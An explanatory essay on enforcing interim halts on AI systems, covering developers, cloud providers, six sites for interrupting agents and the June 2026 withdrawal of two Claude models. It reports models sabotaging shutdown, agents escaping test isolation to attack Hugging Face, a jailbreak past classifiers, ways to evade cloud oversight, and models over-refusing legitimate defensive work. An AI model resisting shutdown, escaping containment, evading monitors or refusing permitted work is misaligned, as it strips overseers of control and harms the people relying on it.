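# Who can enforce an interim halt on AI, and where enforcement fails

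## What an interim halt has to stop, and who controls each part

An interim halt on AI is a provisional order or request to stop training, running or distributing an AI system before the facts are finally established. The issuing authority is the regulator, ministry or court that orders the halt. The executing party carries it out, and may be the AI's developer, a company that rents out computers, a data center operator or an electricity supplier. The issuing authority seldom controls the machines directly. When the US government restricted access to two Claude models in June 2026, for example, their developer, Anthropic, took them offline. A legally valid order can therefore change nothing if it goes to a party that cannot carry it out.

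Unlike a ban or a penalty, an interim halt is provisional and has to work fast. Aviation regulators have long used such orders. On March 13, 2019, days after the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the US Federal Aviation Administration immediately barred American airlines from flying the type and closed US airspace to it. Aircraft already in the air could continue only to their next planned landing. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that the agency acted before any finding of cause, and that it lifted the order in November 2020 only after specifying the corrections that every aircraft needed. Some statutes also limit how long an order can last. Under the US Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency can issue its own emergency order for up to sixty days where a lawsuit would be impracticable.

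Halting an AI system is harder than grounding aircraft. Airlines keep track of their planes, and every plane has to land somewhere. An AI system may be spread over several companies' computers, anyone with the right files can copy it, and it can place an order or delete a record faster than an official can read the complaint.

### Four targets

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, a file of learned numbers. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough hardware can run the model. Training is the computation that produces or changes the weights, and inference is running a trained model to produce outputs. For large models, both require AI chips, which are processors specialized for this work. Analysts often measure computing power in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip.

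*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) separates the capacity to restrict training from the capacity to restrict inference, and treats the spread of weights as a further problem. For an interim halt, it helps to divide inference again, because shutting off a model for everyone and shutting off one program that uses it are jobs for different people. The halt then has four targets: a training run, a model offered as a service, a particular running agent, and the spread of weights.

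The developer can end a training run, and so can whoever operates the chips, often a cloud provider (a company that rents out computing power). Training is in some ways the least disruptive thing to stop, because the public does not yet depend on the model, and developers save the weights at intervals, so a paused run can usually resume. But each saved copy is itself a model that someone can run, and ending the run leaves those copies in place. Barnett and colleagues observe that once developers have trained a dangerous system, measures aimed at training lose much of their relevance and attention has to move to inference.

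A model offered as a service normally has closed weights. The developer keeps the file or shares it with a few chosen hosts, and customers send requests over a network. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) equates closed models with this kind of access. The developer can stop the service everywhere at once, provided the order also covers every host.

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to act through tools, accounts and other software. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) adds that an agent makes plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight. A misbehaving agent may share its model with many harmless users, so the deployer, the firm that put the agent to work, is the natural party to carry out the halt.

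Companies can keep a model's weights private, give some users limited access, or let anyone download them, which makes the model open-weight. *How Open Must Language Models be* defines an open-weight model as one released with its complete weights, a full description of its architecture and enough code to run it on any input. Anyone who has these needs only hardware to run the model. A developer can obey an order not to publish weights, but once they are published, no executing party can undo the release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such releases irreversible for that reason.

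Bills differ in what they count as stopping an AI system. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, defined a full shutdown as one covering the training run, the model and every derivative under the developer's control, which leaves out copies that others hold. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, lists stopping inference, terminating access, suspending an identified pattern of use and shutting the system down. An order that names only one target can easily miss the danger, as when a halt on a training run leaves last year's model on sale.

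### Six sites at which to interrupt an agent

Running agents need closer attention because their parts often belong to different firms. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, divides an agent into the model with its weights and a "scaffold" of fixed text and code around it, which passes the model's requests to tools. When a model is asked to send an email, it only produces a request, and the program that holds the email account sends the message. Perez concludes that ordinary measures against the program will work whatever the model produces. Someone can revoke the program's credentials (the passwords and digital keys that let it into other systems), close its account or cut its connection.

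Instructing the model to stop is much less dependable. Perez reports experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The situations were artificial, and nobody knows how often this happens in ordinary use. The results are still a good reason to put the means of stopping outside the model, as Casper and colleagues also recommend.

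Perez identifies six sites where someone can interrupt a running agent:

| Site | Usual controller | What a stop there achieves | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Model developer | No new output | Instructions the model has already issued |
| Interfaces to tools and services | Deployer | The agent loses a tool | The program, which may retry or take another route |
| The agent program's server | Deployer or cloud provider | The program stops there | The model, for its other users; any new copy of the program |
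| The model's servers | Model developer | The model answers no requests | The program, with its latest tool calls already sent |
| The AI chips | Chip maker or regulator | Buyers cannot get the chips | Chips that customers already have |
| The power supply | Utility or data-center operator | Equipment at that location loses power | Everything housed elsewhere |

Suppose a software firm builds an agent that restocks shops. The agent reads a shop's inventory, emails suppliers, places orders and pays invoices. It calls a second firm's language model, and its program runs on servers that the software firm rents from a third firm, a cloud provider. The agent starts buying unwanted goods and paying unchecked invoices, and an authority orders an interim halt.

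The model's developer can refuse to generate anything more for this customer. It can also take down the servers on which the model runs, but every other customer then loses the model too. These two places to intervene hardly differ in practice when the developer hosts its own model, but they are separate when another company hosts it. Either way, the agent receives no new decisions. Its program keeps running on the cloud provider's machines, however, and will carry out any instructions the model has just issued, such as a payment waiting in a queue. If the software firm wrote the program to fall back on a competitor's model, the interruption may last only seconds.

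The software firm can withdraw the agent's access to tools such as the bank and the email account. This is the most precise stop available and doesn't affect other users, but it depends on the firm knowing every route the agent has. If the firm blocks only the payment service, the agent may try again, use a second payment tool, or email a supplier and order on credit. The bank could also close the account itself, but an order written in a hurry might well overlook the bank.

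If the cloud provider shuts down the rented server, the program stops at once, but the model goes on serving everyone else. The software firm still has the code and can start it on another company's server. An automatic recovery system might also treat the shutdown as a fault and launch a replacement without the firm intending it.

At present, the chips offer little help in enforcing a halt. Perez lists the chip maker or a regulator as the usual controller, but they mostly control who can obtain chips, through measures such as export controls. Once installed, a chip works for whoever runs the server. A hardware-enabled mechanism, a function in the chip or its firmware that reports, limits or blocks its use, could change this. Under some proposals, a chip would stop working unless its authorization was regularly renewed. Even then, the chips running the restocking agent's model would also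 be serving other customers, and blocking a whole chip would cut those customers off.

Cutting the electricity is even less selective. Either the utility or the data-center operator can cut the supply to a site. The operator runs the building, power, cooling and network connections, but may not own the computers inside. A cut affects everything that depends on that supply and nothing else. The shop agent's program and its model probably run in different buildings, so cutting power to one would leave the other running. Perez adds that a power cut may destroy or corrupt the logs that investigators need to reconstruct events. This drawback is especially serious for an interim halt, which is meant to give investigators time to find out what happened.

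Halting the agent at any of the six sites does not undo what it has already done. The emails have been sent, the suppliers have been paid, and the stock records have been changed. Casper and colleagues hold whoever controls the execution environment, whether the deployer, the platform provider or both, responsible for halting the agent and, where necessary, reversing its effects. Good backups could make it possible to repair the shop's own database, but they will not recover a payment from a supplier's bank. Perez would have the law require a delay before certain actions become final, so that a transfer waits before settlement or a deletion stays recoverable. Such a delay helps only if it is in place before the agent acts.

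Perez does not present the six sites as a complete list or an order of operations, and an incident in July 2026 revealed a seventh. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a test found a way to communicate through a shared repository of software components. Some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Cutting off that repository would have targeted the coordination between agents.

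### Four tests for an executing party

Casper and colleagues conclude that in managing the risks of agents "no single actor controls the full stack". An authority that issues a halt therefore has to choose whom to address, and four tests show whether a given party can carry it out.

Whoever enforces a halt must be able to find the activity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the simple argument for an off switch assumes that someone can identify the dangerous activity in time and trace it to components within reach. Barnett and colleagues similarly note that authorities must know where hardware is before they can inspect it or shut it down. In the restocking case, the software firm knows exactly which program to stop, while the electricity company cannot tell that the agent exists. Activity can also be stopped in one place before anyone knows its origin. Hugging Face detected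 the July intrusion and ended it on its own systems without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents. In the meantime, an authority that wanted to halt those agents at their origin would not have known whom to order.

A party can stop the activity only if it has working control of at least one site and can use that control without creating a worse hazard. S.B. 1047 would have made developers consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The party must also be able to tell a genuine order from a false one. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

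Compelling a halt may be difficult, because the actor with legal authority over a system may have no technical control over it, and the firm that does may be earning money from keeping it running. Voluntary cooperation can achieve a good deal, as it did against the Conficker computer worm from 2008, when antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it. But one participant said afterwards that the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

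A halt also has to keep the activity from restarting elsewhere. Barnett and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward technically to shut down AI systems that are confined to data centers. They doubt that anyone could shut down a system that had spread across personal computers, and the last resorts they list for further research include switching off parts of the electrical grid. But an activity could usually restart without spreading that widely. The restocking agent needs only a copy of its code and a newly rented server, and an open-weight model needs only suitable hardware and one copy downloaded before the order.

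## AI developers: the June 2026 withdrawal of two Claude models

When a model has closed weights, an issuing authority will normally turn to the developer first. The developer controls the software on the servers that answer requests, manages customer accounts, and issues the access keys that identify customers' programs. It can therefore cut off one customer or all of them without physical access to the hardware. Anthropic cut off one customer in the spring of 2026, when the US government asked it to end a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos, its strongest model for finding flaws in software. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that Anthropic complied quickly.

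Shutting off an entire model is technically not much harder. On the evening of June 12, Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, ran a script that sent a greeting to Claude Fable 5 about once a minute. The model responded at 9:57 pm Eastern time. At 9:59 the script received an error message that recommended a different Claude model. Anthropic had received the government's order more than four and a half hours earlier, but shutting off the model seems to have taken little of that time.

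### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released two versions of one model on June 9. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look like help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity program. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that nobody objected. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dawn, cites a person close to Anthropic who said that the government had approved the release.

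Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets around its safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also sells access to its models. The researchers notified Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and they suggested taking it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

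On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 pm and said the company had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, but gave no details. Herrera and Nolan describe the demand as a choice between fixing the jailbreak and removing the models. The deadline passed at about 2:30 pm with Fable still online.

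The written directive arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a license before providing either model to anyone abroad or to a foreign national anywhere, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic announced that it disagreed but would comply. Willison could still use Fable at 9:01 pm and lost access at 9:59 pm. The government's earlier deadline by telephone had achieved nothing on its own. Access ended about nine hours after that call and a little over four and a half hours after the letter.

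### Why everyone lost access

The directive did not tell Anthropic to withdraw the models from Americans. But US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic needed to know each user's nationality, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that it had no reliable way to check this in real time. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and took effect at once, which left no time to build such a check.

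Checking passports at sign-up would not have solved the problem either, because many people reach a model indirectly, through a sales platform, coding tool or agent that their employer has built it into. In these cases the developer sees the employer's access key and may not know who is using the model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned its clients that foreign staff who used such tools might count as recipients of an export.

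Anthropic could sort its traffic by model, and it left every other Claude model running. It could also sort by account, as the telecommunications case shows. But it did not record users' nationality, so a restriction on some users became, in Anthropic's words, the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". An issuing authority that wants a narrow halt has to define it using information the executing party already has.

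Customers could also reach Fable through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and through GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot. Lutnick had written only to Anthropic, which passed the instruction on. In a notice preserved by IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), Amazon Web Services told its customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke both models "for all users in all regions". Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) timestamps the notice at 9:26 pm Eastern time, half an hour before Willison's script failed. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable throughout Copilot the same day, citing Anthropic's announcement.

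These hosts acted at their supplier's request, so the government did not have to find and instruct each of them. This arrangement depends on the developer knowing every host and on each host complying. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to confirm that no provider was still routing requests to the suspended models through a secondary platform.

### How the halt ended

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, and met officials at the Commerce Department the next day. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. One difficulty was that nobody had specified what would end the halt. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that no one could bypass, which many specialists consider impossible for any current model. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios (*They screwed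 us*, 2026) that a change of attitude might suffice instead, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy", which is not a condition an engineer can test. The 737 MAX order, by contrast, ended with a specified set of corrections.

Lutnick first eased the restrictions on June 26, in a second letter. It allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of organizations and their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it again. The list covered more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable remained under the original restrictions. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios's *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

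The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable returned to users worldwide on Anthropic's own services on July 1, after more than eighteen days without public access. Customers of the three outside clouds waited somewhat longer. Perez points out that the models came back in stages and on the basis of evidence, and that current rules on stopping AI barely cover how a halted model returns to service.

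The return depended on a new classifier, which Anthropic trained to recognize the behavior described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, Fable's users see a notice, and a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles the request instead. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, judged them extraordinarily strong.

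The fix also made the model refuse more harmless requests during routine programming. Such refusals can hurt the people that safeguards are meant to protect. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face first tried to defend itself with Anthropic's models, but they refused. Fortune (2026) reports that it had to use an open Chinese model instead.

As part of the settlement, Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, assign its own staff and computing power to government testing, and report significant jailbreaks promptly. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers were using against a power grid, it promised to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity, but it did not commit to taking the model offline.

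### The reasons and the objections

Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The jailbreak made this risk more pressing because Fable's safeguards were the reason the public was allowed to use it. Officials also had older concerns. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, quotes no official by name but reports that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company, according to Fortune (2026). The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable's release.

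The administration also blamed Anthropic's conduct. A source familiar with its thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. Politico reported, according to IAPP, that officials thought Amazon's findings were proof enough and turned to export controls only as a last resort.

Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the procedure. It argued that the jailbreak was narrow, since it got the model to find some software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. The company argued that if a finding like this justified a recall, no developer could release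 a new model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process based on technical facts.

Many security professionals agreed. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, had read Amazon's report and said the researchers had asked what any defender would ask. More than 80 executives and experts, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Danny Jenkins of the security company ThreatLocker doubted that the order would hinder criminals, who do not care about export rules. He had just used a weaker Claude model to run a complete ransomware attack on a test machine.

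Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that Amazon's examples did not reveal a unique danger, but it is weaker evidence about Fable as a whole. Confirming a flaw in code that someone has already picked out is easier than finding it in a large program, and the government was worried about what else the bypass might unlock. Interim halts are meant for this kind of uncertainty, and the government did not need to prove harm before ordering one. But it gave Anthropic no written account of the danger, which made the order hard to contest and, for two weeks, hard to satisfy.

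### What made the halt work, and what it did not test

The order succeeded in taking the two models off the market. The weights were closed and only a few companies hosted the models, all of them in contact with Anthropic, so the government knew whom to write to. Most importantly, Anthropic obeyed, though it thought the order was mistaken and lawyers doubted its legality. The company had strong reasons to obey, as it was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation near a trillion dollars. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the administration could have endangered that plan.

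The halt may not have removed the danger. Users who lost Fable could switch at once to Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model, and if Anthropic's tests are right, those models could do everything described in Amazon's report.

We don't know what would have happened if Anthropic had refused to comply. There is a hint in the hours before the letter, when the company kept Fable running despite a direct demand from the government until a legal order arrived. If it had ignored the order too, Lutnick could have sought penalties, but those would not in themselves have taken the models offline. The government would have needed someone else to do that, most likely the cloud companies.

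The directive restricted who could receive two finished models, but it did not restrict training. Anthropic remained free to train their successor and could keep the weights of both models on its servers.

The order also left a gap for internal use, because it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models but not its American ones. The company could lawfully have kept using Mythos for its own research. For some dangers, internal use matters most. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test, so withdrawing a public product would not have stopped them. An outsider could confirm with a simple script that Fable was no longer publicly available, but has no such way to check whether a company is running its own model internally.

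### Halts without compulsion

Governments can also ask developers to limit a release voluntarily. In late June, while Anthropic's models were still restricted, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to do this with its next model, GPT-5.6. On June 26, OpenAI began with a preview for a small group of partners and told the government who they were. It complied with some reluctance, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written to staff that this approach was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). General release followed about two weeks later.

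The government had little legal basis for its request to OpenAI. Perez traces its leverage to voluntary testing agreements dating from 2024. A White House official denied that the government had cleared the model, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). President Trump's June 2 executive order rules out mandatory licensing of new models. Still, every developer had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and one person familiar with that episode called the result a de facto licensing regime. This may partly explain OpenAI's cooperation, although the company had been discussing the release with officials since before the order. The request was also easier to grant because OpenAI was postponing a product that nobody yet relied on, whereas Anthropic had to take one away from its customers.

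OpenAI's next halt involved its unreleased model Astra. On August 7, after finding that the model might pose critical cybersecurity risks, OpenAI slowed its release and introduced isolated environments and closer monitoring for internal tests, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also halted some internal activities with the model, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training for two weeks. This voluntary halt covered training and internal use, which the June order had not, but OpenAI chose its scope and decided when it ended.

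OpenAI then wrote a standing rule for such cases (Fortune, 2026). Automated monitors must alert its safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must immediately pause the training run or evaluation. This is an interim halt in the strict sense, because doubt is enough to trigger it. It should also be much faster than the June order, taking at most an hour from detection. But it works only if the monitors detect the problem, and OpenAI can change the rule at any time.

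Astra had a limited release in September. OpenAI confirmed that the model met the company's threshold for critical cyber capability. Like Anthropic, OpenAI had new controls in place when its halt ended. It had encrypted the saved copies of the model and required an alignment evaluation, which checks for harmful tendencies in the model's own behavior, before internal use.

Another company may interpret similar evidence differently. In mid-August Anthropic declared that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two months earlier it had called for a global pause in AI development. These positions are compatible, since a company can favor a collective pause without being willing to pause alone. But they suggest that a developer's promise to halt will be least dependable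 when its competitors are still developing AI.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed addressing this problem by placing outside evaluators inside the leading laboratories and coordinating checkpoints as models become more capable. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to accepting the evaluators. Perez objects that such plans address the pace of development but not who may stop a system that is already running.

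## Cloud and hosting companies

If Anthropic had refused to obey the June order, the government would have had to turn to the companies whose machines ran its models. A cloud provider controls access to its chips through customer accounts, which it can close without the customer's help. How precisely it can act depends on what it sells. Amazon offers Claude as a ready-made service, so it knows which model answers each request, and on June 12 it could withdraw Fable and leave other models running. When a customer rents bare machines and loads its own software, the provider sees only an account and a number of busy chips, so it may have little way to tell which machines are running a model named in an order.

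### How a provider would carry out a halt

The provider first has to match the name in the order to account numbers, which may well be the slowest step. A large developer often has dozens of accounts, some under the names of subsidiaries, and it may have bought others through a reseller whose name is the only one in the provider's records. An issuing authority can save hours by putting account numbers in the order. The provider then has to find the right machines, because a company ordered to stop a training run may also run its payroll or a hospital's booking system on the same cloud. If customers have labeled their machines honestly, the labels help. Otherwise the provider can look for the hardware that the activity would need, such as several thousand AI chips on a fast shared network.

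The provider should block large transfers out of the customer's storage before doing anything the customer will notice. A customer with a ten-gigabit connection can copy out a one-terabyte file of weights in less than fifteen minutes, and after that the halt covers only one copy of the model. Warning the customer in advance is therefore risky.

The provider can then suspend the accounts. Blocking passwords keeps people from logging in, but programs do most of the work in a cloud account, and they use access keys. Some keys are temporary and keep working for hours after the provider blocks logins, unless it also revokes them one by one or blocks everything they are allowed to do. Even then, machines that are already running keep running, so a training run can continue with nobody logged in.

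The provider has to switch off any automatic system that would start replacements, then stop the machines themselves. Removing some of the chips from a large training run usually stalls the rest, because they exchange results at every step. Letting the run save its state one final time spares the customer some lost work and gives investigators better evidence, but it also leaves behind a newer version of a model that somebody thinks is dangerous. Either way, the provider should copy the disks before stopping the machines, because some rented servers lose their local data when they shut down.

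Large developers reserve chips months or years ahead, and a customer that keeps its reservation during a halt can start again as soon as one of its accounts works. The provider can set the customer's allowance to zero and hold the chips idle, or rent them to somebody else. At $2 an hour each, holding 10,000 chips idle costs nearly half a million dollars a day. But if the provider rents them out, the customer may wait months for replacements even after an investigation clears it, which is a heavy penalty for a provisional order. The order should specify which option the provider must take and who pays.

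The hardest part is keeping the customer from coming back under another name. The provider can compare new accounts with the old one's payment cards, internet addresses and owners. It can also watch for customers who want the same unusual quantity of hardware. This works for a large training run because few customers rent thousands of connected chips. It hardly works for an agent like the one that restocks shops, because anybody with a new email address and a payment card can rent the one ordinary server it needs.

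### What the provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough account of what cloud companies know about their customers. It draws on the privacy policies of large and small providers and on interviews with six of them. Providers already collect most of the useful information in order to send bills, detect fraud and maintain their machines.

| Information | What it reveals | Reliability |
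|---|---|---|
| Names, payment cards, internet addresses | Who claims to hold the account | Customers can falsify much of it |
| Chips rented and hours used | The most computing the customer can have done | Very hard to falsify |
| Power draw and traffic between machines | Whether the work resembles training or inference | Customers can disguise it, probably at a cost in speed |
| Activity of individual chips | A closer estimate of the computing done | Open to the same disguises, and only some providers collect it |
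| Code, data and weights | Which model is running | Providers normally do not look |

A cloud company can estimate from billing records alone how much computation a customer could have done. It multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the time rented and the share of top speed that such work usually reaches. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at full speed. If a customer rents 10,000 of them for 30 days and runs them at 40% of that speed, the chips perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the level above which the EU AI Act puts extra duties on a model's developer. The bill does not show whether the customer used this computation for one large model or fifty small ones.

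Power and traffic patterns can help a cloud provider distinguish training from inference. In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data mostly with each other. During inference, chips steadily receive requests from outside and send back answers. Software trained on records from an MIT computing center could sort AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt that this figure would hold in a commercial cloud, where hardware and software vary far more, and say that even a 5% error rate may be too high. If a provider checked 1,000 large jobs to find one forbidden job, it would wrongly flag about fifty. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the method as usable today with cooperative customers, but adds that nobody has systematically tested it against customers who are trying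 to evade it.

A cloud provider normally doesn't know which model a customer is running, or why. It could find out by reading the customer's code and data, but providers promise not to do this except to keep their systems working or when the law compels them. Heim and colleagues therefore consider it highly feasible to cut off an account but, for now, impossible to cut off a particular model without reading that code and data. A provider that can't sort workloads by model will have to stop all the work in an account, or all of it above a certain size, much as Anthropic had to withdraw Fable from everybody.

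Confidential computing might eventually let customers prove a specific fact about their work, such as that a particular safety test took place, without revealing anything else. The chip runs the work in a sealed area that the provider cannot read, and it can issue a signed statement about that fact. Developers have not yet shown that this works at full scale, and in the meantime the seal also keeps out providers that have good reason to inspect the work. The provider can still switch the machine off.

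A host can sometimes stop an intruder without knowing who it is. Hugging Face ended the July attack by responding to what the intruders were doing, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents.

### The case for making clouds intermediaries

Heim and colleagues want governments to use cloud companies as they already use banks and airlines. A bank checks who its customers are, keeps records, reports suspicious payments and freezes accounts. An airline checks passengers' identities and can refuse to let them board. In the same way, a cloud company would protect the models on its machines from theft, record who used how much computing power, verify what developers tell regulators, and enforce decisions by limiting access.

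Enforcing a halt through cloud companies is attractive partly because few of them can supply the computing power for a leading model, and each typically serves several developers. Only the few customers who use computing power on a very large scale would need checking. A cloud company can also withdraw computing power it has already supplied, whereas a government that has allowed a chip to be sold generally cannot get it back.

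In the part of the proposal most relevant to interim halts, a cloud company might slow or limit a suspicious workload while somebody investigates, much as a bank holds a payment for review. That would do less damage than closing the account, and the company could do it on weaker evidence. Heim and colleagues also separate verification from enforcement. The evidence for a halt may come from an intelligence agency or a whistleblower, so a provider may have to act on information that isn't in its own records.

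They acknowledge that the US government would need new legal authority before it could make providers halt training runs or deployed models that break safety rules. It would also have to settle when a developer may lose access, how regulators and providers communicate, and how a customer can appeal. Perez likewise proposes an emergency power to order stops at the infrastructure level. The need for an appeal is easy to underestimate. Unlike a bank customer whose money is wrongly frozen and then released, a developer that loses its chips for a month in a close race may not recover its position.

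Ansari notes that a customer refused by one provider can get around the refusal by dividing its work among several others or going abroad. Inference is easy to divide because each copy of a model works independently. Training is harder to divide because the chips have to exchange so much data, but a developer could train for a few weeks with one provider, then copy the saved model to another and continue there. Neither provider would see a run large enough to report. Heim and colleagues suggest monitoring the rate of computing as well as the total, because each stage would still need a very large group of chips. They also suggest that providers share information with each other, and they think the scheme depends on many countries adopting it.

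A developer's ability to move its work to another provider undermines an interim halt less than a permanent ban. If the developer needs several weeks to find 10,000 chips elsewhere, it has in effect been halted for that time, which may be long enough to examine the model. But a small workload may take only minutes to move.

A more serious problem is that some developers don't rent computing power at all. Google trains its models in its own data centers, and Meta has long built its own too. Ordering Google's cloud division to cut off Google's AI researchers offers no more assurance than ordering the researchers to stop, because both orders depend on Google to comply. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to computing power that a company supplies to itself, so that nobody could escape them by calling a training run internal. This would close the gap in the rules, but there would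 still be no independent party able to cut off the computing power.

Many of the remaining developers have close financial ties to their cloud providers. OpenAI has long worked with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon and Google. Heim and colleagues warn that developers and providers have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, since both profit from rapid progress. They suggest outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps licenses for cloud companies. The June order complicates this concern, because Amazon told the government about the jailbreak. Amazon also develops its own models. A regulator that relies on such companies has to worry that a provider will protect its investment or be too quick to cut off a competitor.

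### What happened when providers cut customers off

Cloud companies have cut off prominent customers for reasons unrelated to AI safety. They relied mostly on their own contracts, which give them wide discretion and which customers rarely negotiate.

On January 9, 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon told the social network Parler that it would suspend the site's account the following night. Amazon had been sending Parler examples of posts that encouraged violence and did not believe Parler could remove such posts fast enough. The site went offline little more than a day after the warning. Parler sued on January 11, arguing among other things that the contract gave it thirty days to fix a breach. On January 21, Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order Amazon to restore service while the case continued. The contract also allowed Amazon to suspend or terminate an account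 immediately for a breach, and Parler had not denied being in breach. By the middle of February, Parler was back online with another host.

A contract can therefore let a provider halt a customer's service very quickly, and the customer may find it difficult to reverse the halt in court. But Amazon's terms of service allowed it to suspend Parler without obliging it to, so an authority that relies on such terms needs the provider's agreement. The terms also don't bind other providers, and Parler was able to return after about five weeks. Parler needed only ordinary servers, whereas a developer looking for thousands of AI chips would have had fewer alternatives.

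Microsoft had less success when it cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on July 18, 2025, and four days later Microsoft suspended its services to the company, including email. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had paid for the services and that neither Indian nor American law required Microsoft to withdraw them. Microsoft restored them by July 30, before the court had ruled.

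The suspension lasted about eight days. Microsoft faced conflicting demands from an authority in one jurisdiction and a customer in another, and it ended the suspension after the customer went to court in its own country. An interim halt on a foreign developer could easily face the same problem. The cloud company will have staff, customers and buildings in the developer's country, and a judge there may see no reason to honor a foreign order. Even so, eight days without email is a considerable disruption for a refiner, and an interim halt may have served its purpose before a court reverses it.

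Microsoft moved much more slowly, and more selectively, when the customer was part of the Israeli military. On August 6, 2025, the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. The company opened a review on August 15, and on September 25 its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled certain storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defense ministry. Microsoft continued to provide the ministry's other services.

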